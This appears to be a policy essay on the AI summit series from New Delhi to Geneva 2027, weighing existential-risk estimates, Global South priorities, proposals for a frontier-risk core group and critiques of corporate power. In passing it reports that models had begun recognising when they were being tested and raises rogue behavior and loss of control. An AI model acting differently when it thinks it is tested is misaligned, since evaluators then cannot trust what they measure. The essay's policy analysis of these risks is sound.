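Abhishek Singh's main reply to the critics was that "the worst has not come true" over the previous two years. Two years without an AI catastrophe does little to show whether the chance of one is, for example, 10% a year or 0.1%. The chance of getting through two years without one is 81% (0.9 × 0.9) at the higher rate and 99.8% at the lower. Someone who began by considering the two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one, but only by about 55% to 45%.

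Two years without a catastrophe rule out only extremely high estimates of the annual risk. Even if the risk had been 78% a year, there would still have been about a 5% chance of avoiding one in both years.

The calculation also favours Singh because it uses the same risk for every year, whereas most safety researchers expect the risk to rise as models improve.

A better test is whether the abilities that would make a catastrophe possible have appeared. By that test, the same two years were less comforting. An attacker had automated most of an intrusion, several developers could no longer rule out that their models would help novices with biological weapons, and models had begun to recognise when someone was testing them. None of this proves that a disaster is coming, but it is evidence about the risk that an official who looked only for disasters would miss.

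### Whether existential risk is the wrong place to start

In June, Balaraman Ravindran told Nidhi Singh that it is fine for countries that do not depend on AI for basic services to discuss existential risk. In the Global South, he said, AI could improve health care, schooling and government, so it would be wrong to start the conversation by announcing "a 0.0001 percent existential risk from AI".

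In Singh and Ravindran's conversation, he gave that figure, one in a million, without a source, a time period or a definition of existential risk, so it does not appear to rest on any estimate. He probably meant "very small". The transcript is machine-generated, but nothing suggests that the number is an error.

Much of the argument depends on Ravindran's figure. A one-in-a-million chance of losing about 8 billion people is an expected loss of 8,000 lives, counting only people alive today. Better health care could save far more, so if the figure were right, a health minister would have good reason to focus almost entirely on health care. At 1%, the expected loss would be 80 million lives, and the minister would have to take both health care and AI risk seriously.

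In 2023, Dario Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10–25%, at least 100,000 times Ravindran's figure. The two are not strictly comparable, because a catastrophe need not mean extinction. Both are also personal judgements. With experts so far apart, nobody can responsibly treat either one in a million or 25% as the agreed figure.

Regardless of the number, Ravindran also had a point that people waiting for a doctor may stop listening to a speaker who begins with extinction. Josephine Teo had said something similar about her colleagues in Southeast Asia. Some safety advocates accept part of the blame. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, told Transformer that their field had historically done a poor job of including the Global South.

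But this only justifies putting another subject first. A prime minister could discuss clinics and crop yields and then spend two minutes on pathogens, but none of the four speeches examined earlier did so. Ravindran warned against an "exclusive" focus on safety, but the Future of Life Institute had not asked for one. Severe misuse can also matter without threatening human survival. A pandemic that killed 1% of a country's population would not be an existential catastrophe, but a country with too few doctors would find it particularly hard to handle.

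Asked later in the podcast which risk gets too little attention, Ravindran chose people's emotional dependence on AI. He said researchers should not put off studying it until they had dealt with existential risk, since there were enough people to study everything. This sensible argument also applies in reverse, because a summit with several hundred sessions had enough people and rooms to discuss loss of control without neglecting health care.

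### A separate group for frontier risk

Lucia Velasco, a researcher affiliated with the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative, co-wrote a 2025 paper that suggested two tracks, so organisers would not have to choose one. The leading AI countries and companies would form a core group on the safety and governance of advanced AI. A second, much broader forum would discuss how AI can serve the public.

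Her reasoning is mainly about incentives. She asked Transformer why an AI superpower would discuss national security with a country at the opposite end of AI development. If a new model at a particular facility had shown signs of "rogue behavior", she argued, it would make no sense to discuss the details with every government. Her argument is plausible, because officials are more likely to admit a weakness to ten people than to delegations from 100 countries, and some details could help an attacker.

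This would harm countries outside the group. For example, its members might learn that a new model can break into a type of banking software used worldwide, and repair their own banks within a week. A country outside the group would hear about the flaw only when the software company published a fix, which attackers could also study, and its banks might take months to install it. Its citizens would face the same danger but have no say in how the group handled it.

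A core group could reduce this disadvantage by passing on warnings. The Future of Life Institute asked every government to name a contact point for AI safety, even if it has no safety institute, so that no country misses information about threats. But countries outside the core group would still have no vote on whether a model was safe enough to release, and they would have to live with the group's decision.

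India's place would be uncertain, since it has no frontier models and does not belong to the Network. Ravindran said in June that a country of India's size should try to join the two leading AI countries, "if at all possible", instead of only negotiating with them for access.

Chatham House also preferred smaller meetings, but it wanted experts or regional groups to develop solutions in them and larger gatherings to spread those solutions later. One example was the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI the following week, which Chinese scientists would attend. Chatham House warned that small groups can reproduce the inequalities of power that have obstructed AI governance. A meeting of scientists would threaten excluded governments less than a club of great powers would, but it would also have less authority over companies.

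Small groups do not necessarily concentrate on the worst dangers. The Network has only ten members, and its first detailed guidance left out most of the tests that matter for loss of control and weapons. A core group would also need to include the United States and China, and a smaller meeting will not persuade the US government to discuss frontier risk if it does not want to.

### The value of keeping the forum

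Several people who expected little from the New Delhi summit still wanted the series to continue. An unnamed international governance expert cited by Transformer imagined something bad happening in 2029 and every government agreeing that it had to act. If the summits had ended by then, governments would have to organise a meeting from scratch. Chatham House also endorsed the view that an imperfect summit is better than none.

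Singh and Cuéllar discussed the familiar complaint that summits produce photographs and unenforced promises. Cuéllar replied that he would rather live in a world with these summits than without them. He pointed to the eradication of smallpox, the fall in nuclear weapons from about 70,000 to about 12,000, and the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and said all three involved many meetings that seemed to accomplish nothing.

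He chose successes, however, and a list of failed negotiations would include just as many dull meetings. The successes also involved specific tasks, such as counting warheads or phasing out the chemicals named in the ozone treaty. The Delhi Declaration gives governments nothing similar to count or phase out.

The argument about a future emergency is more convincing, but it depends on who keeps attending the summits. The UN's Global Dialogue is open to every country, so governments could meet there without the summits. But the summits also attract the heads of the leading AI companies, who, as Deshmukh and colleagues complained, ignore other international forums. In an emergency involving a particular model, it would be very useful to include the person who could order it switched off. It would help even more if the officials at the meeting already understood the danger, but a trade fair does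 little to prepare them.

The summits are at least set to continue. Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host the 2027 summit and the United Arab Emirates the 2028 one (Swissinfo, 2026).

### Critics of corporate power

Other critics thought the earlier summits had given frontier risk too much attention, or at least that other problems deserved more. Deshmukh and colleagues argued that the formal agreements covered "a narrow band of future-looking risks" and contained much less on workers, competition and children's safety online. They also asked whether civil society groups should attend the summits at all, given that the most effective campaigns against the AI industry are national or local.

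Their main concern was who holds power over AI. They wrote that India might supply users, data and start-ups while American companies kept control of the underlying models and computing power. They pointed to India's open digital payments system, which was supposed to reduce dependence on big technology companies. Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe now dominate it. This is a useful warning about Narendra Modi's hopes for open AI, because a few companies can still control a system in practice when anyone is free to use it.

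After the summit, *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), a Brookings commentary, found that much of this had come true. Civil society groups had no place in the main discussions on the day the technology executives attended. Alondra Nelson raised this on what Alanoca and Okolo call the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room in the last session of the last day. Amber Sinha made a similar criticism in Tech Policy Press. By their account, Sinha used an analysis of the agenda by the Internet Freedom Foundation, Apar Gupta's organisation, to show that "democratization" had left little room for sharing power or holding anyone accountable.

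Although these critics and safety researchers focus on different subjects, both groups distrust voluntary promises and want outsiders to be able to check what companies do. Deshmukh and colleagues wrote that such promises can create "the illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before, and the same could be said of the Seoul commitments that nobody in New Delhi reviewed. Karen Hao, a journalist who has written a book about OpenAI, said on Nelson's panel that Sam Altman supports only cosmetic regulation. Altman's proposal for an international body with no stated powers gives her claim some support.

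Alanoca and Okolo also regretted that the summit had moved away from both safety and social questions. They listed AI Safety Connect among the side events where people shut out of the main agenda could still meet. Jaan Tallinn's complaint about a "cutthroat race" between companies would have fit in their commentary.

They disagree more about remedies. Velasco's core group would bring governments and companies together in private, which is close to what AI Now has criticised at every summit. Alanoca and Okolo object to closed systems that governments cannot audit. Releasing models openly would weaken the companies' control over them, but it would also let attackers remove the safeguards. Giving independent auditors access to closed models would partly address both concerns, though the companies would still own the technology.

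Critics also disagree about priorities. A campaigner with one hour of a minister's time must choose between discussing workers who are losing their jobs now and a weapon that may never exist. There is better evidence for present harms, and the people affected can say what they need, but a catastrophe could do more harm, and nobody could compensate the victims afterwards. More information about AI would narrow this disagreement but probably not end it, because people also differ on how much weight to give a small chance of an enormous loss.

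### Second thoughts after the spring

By June, models could find and exploit software flaws on their own, which Nidhi Singh said would have seemed speculative a year earlier. She still rejected the claim that India had neglected safety, but now thought frontier risks had made the working group's products more urgent.

Ravindran's view changed only in part. He compared the development to a "black swan", an event nobody sees coming, and called it alarming for anyone who was complacent. He was especially worried that open-weight models, which anyone can download, seemed to have significant abilities of the same kind. But he still thought software could be made secure, and expected a new equilibrium in which developers use AI to check all code for flaws before releasing it. He gave his figure of one in a million in the same conversation, so the new models had evidently not changed his mind about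 existential risk.

Governments had been worried about cybersecurity since Bletchley, so it is too generous to them to compare this to a black swan. Ravindran conceded that people could have anticipated something like this. His new equilibrium is plausible for large software companies, which can fix a product within days. A hospital with ten-year-old equipment will take much longer, and attackers will have the advantage until it catches up.

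The episode also weakens Abhishek Singh's argument. The worst still hadn't happened, but an ability that governments had worried about in 2023 appeared a few months after he cited the years without a disaster as reassurance.

Access to the strongest models also became a more urgent matter for India. Companies were restricting some of these models, and Ravindran noted that two countries controlled nearly all of them. He expected India to move from negotiating with companies to negotiating with other governments, using access to its large market as leverage. In February, the Future of Life Institute had recommended using the same leverage to obtain safety testing, which India could request along with access to the models.

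Catastrophic risk became more prominent elsewhere in the second half of the year. A UN News article, republished by Global Issues as *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), presented avoiding such harm as part of the central question for the Global Dialogue in July. At a launch in Geneva that month, the Strategic Foresight Group, a Mumbai think tank, recommended testing frontier models before release and reporting incidents within 72 hours. Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026) lists cyber, biological and autonomous AI threats among the group's concerns, so at least one Indian organisation was asking for nearly everything the Delhi Declaration had left out.

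*Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert* (Reich, 2026) reports that 22 heads of state and government called in September for stricter international oversight of the most capable AI systems. Its headline also mentions critics who feared a sham solution. About as many national leaders had gone to New Delhi, where their joint text did not contain the word "risk". The new models, the companies' own warnings and the work of the UN's scientific panel may all have contributed to this change, but their effects are hard to separate.

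### Plans for Geneva

The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Council's August press release, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and lists two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The word "safe" has returned, but the announcement does not mention frontier models, loss of control or severe misuse. The government put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of CERN, in charge of carrying out the plans.

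Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, has said little to suggest that catastrophic risk will be central. At the Global Dialogue in July, he spoke on behalf of about 40 countries and named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions as threats, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He also said Switzerland would emphasise the participation of developing countries, the feature of the New Delhi summit that Ravindran most wants Geneva to retain. Two days later, Rösti called for international AI regulation within as lean a framework as possible, according to *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026).

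Other Swiss officials and politicians have been more open to addressing catastrophic AI risk. In a statement, *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider said that the hosts would build on the outcomes of all four earlier summits. Taken literally, this includes the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul thresholds. *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026) reported that in October, members of parliament from every parliamentary group demanded that global AI risks be at the centre of the summit.

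In *Building Momentum*, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together, promised to track progress on the commitments from every summit. It also promised to hold regular calls to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts. If the tracking covers the Seoul commitments, delegates in Geneva could have the comparison of companies' safety frameworks that nobody produced for New Delhi.

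On 13 November, Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported that the Swiss government had rejected a motion calling for international rules on severe AI risks, although it shared some of the motion's aims. Twelve days later, Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament, wrote that the government was recommending a motion from all the parliamentary groups. These are probably two separate motions, since Inside IT described the rejected one as the first.

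Andrey (2026), in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, wants the Geneva summit to create an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, as already exists for nuclear energy, major banks and dangerous biological and chemical substances. He also wants independent testing, because developers still mostly check their own models. He suggests that Switzerland's national cybersecurity testing institute could do some of this testing, and that Geneva could become the place where countries negotiate rules for the most critical AI, as Basel is for banks. He says the Swiss government was hesitant at first and has become more ambitious. Even with the government's support, a Swiss motion becomes binding only after both chambers of parliament have passed it.
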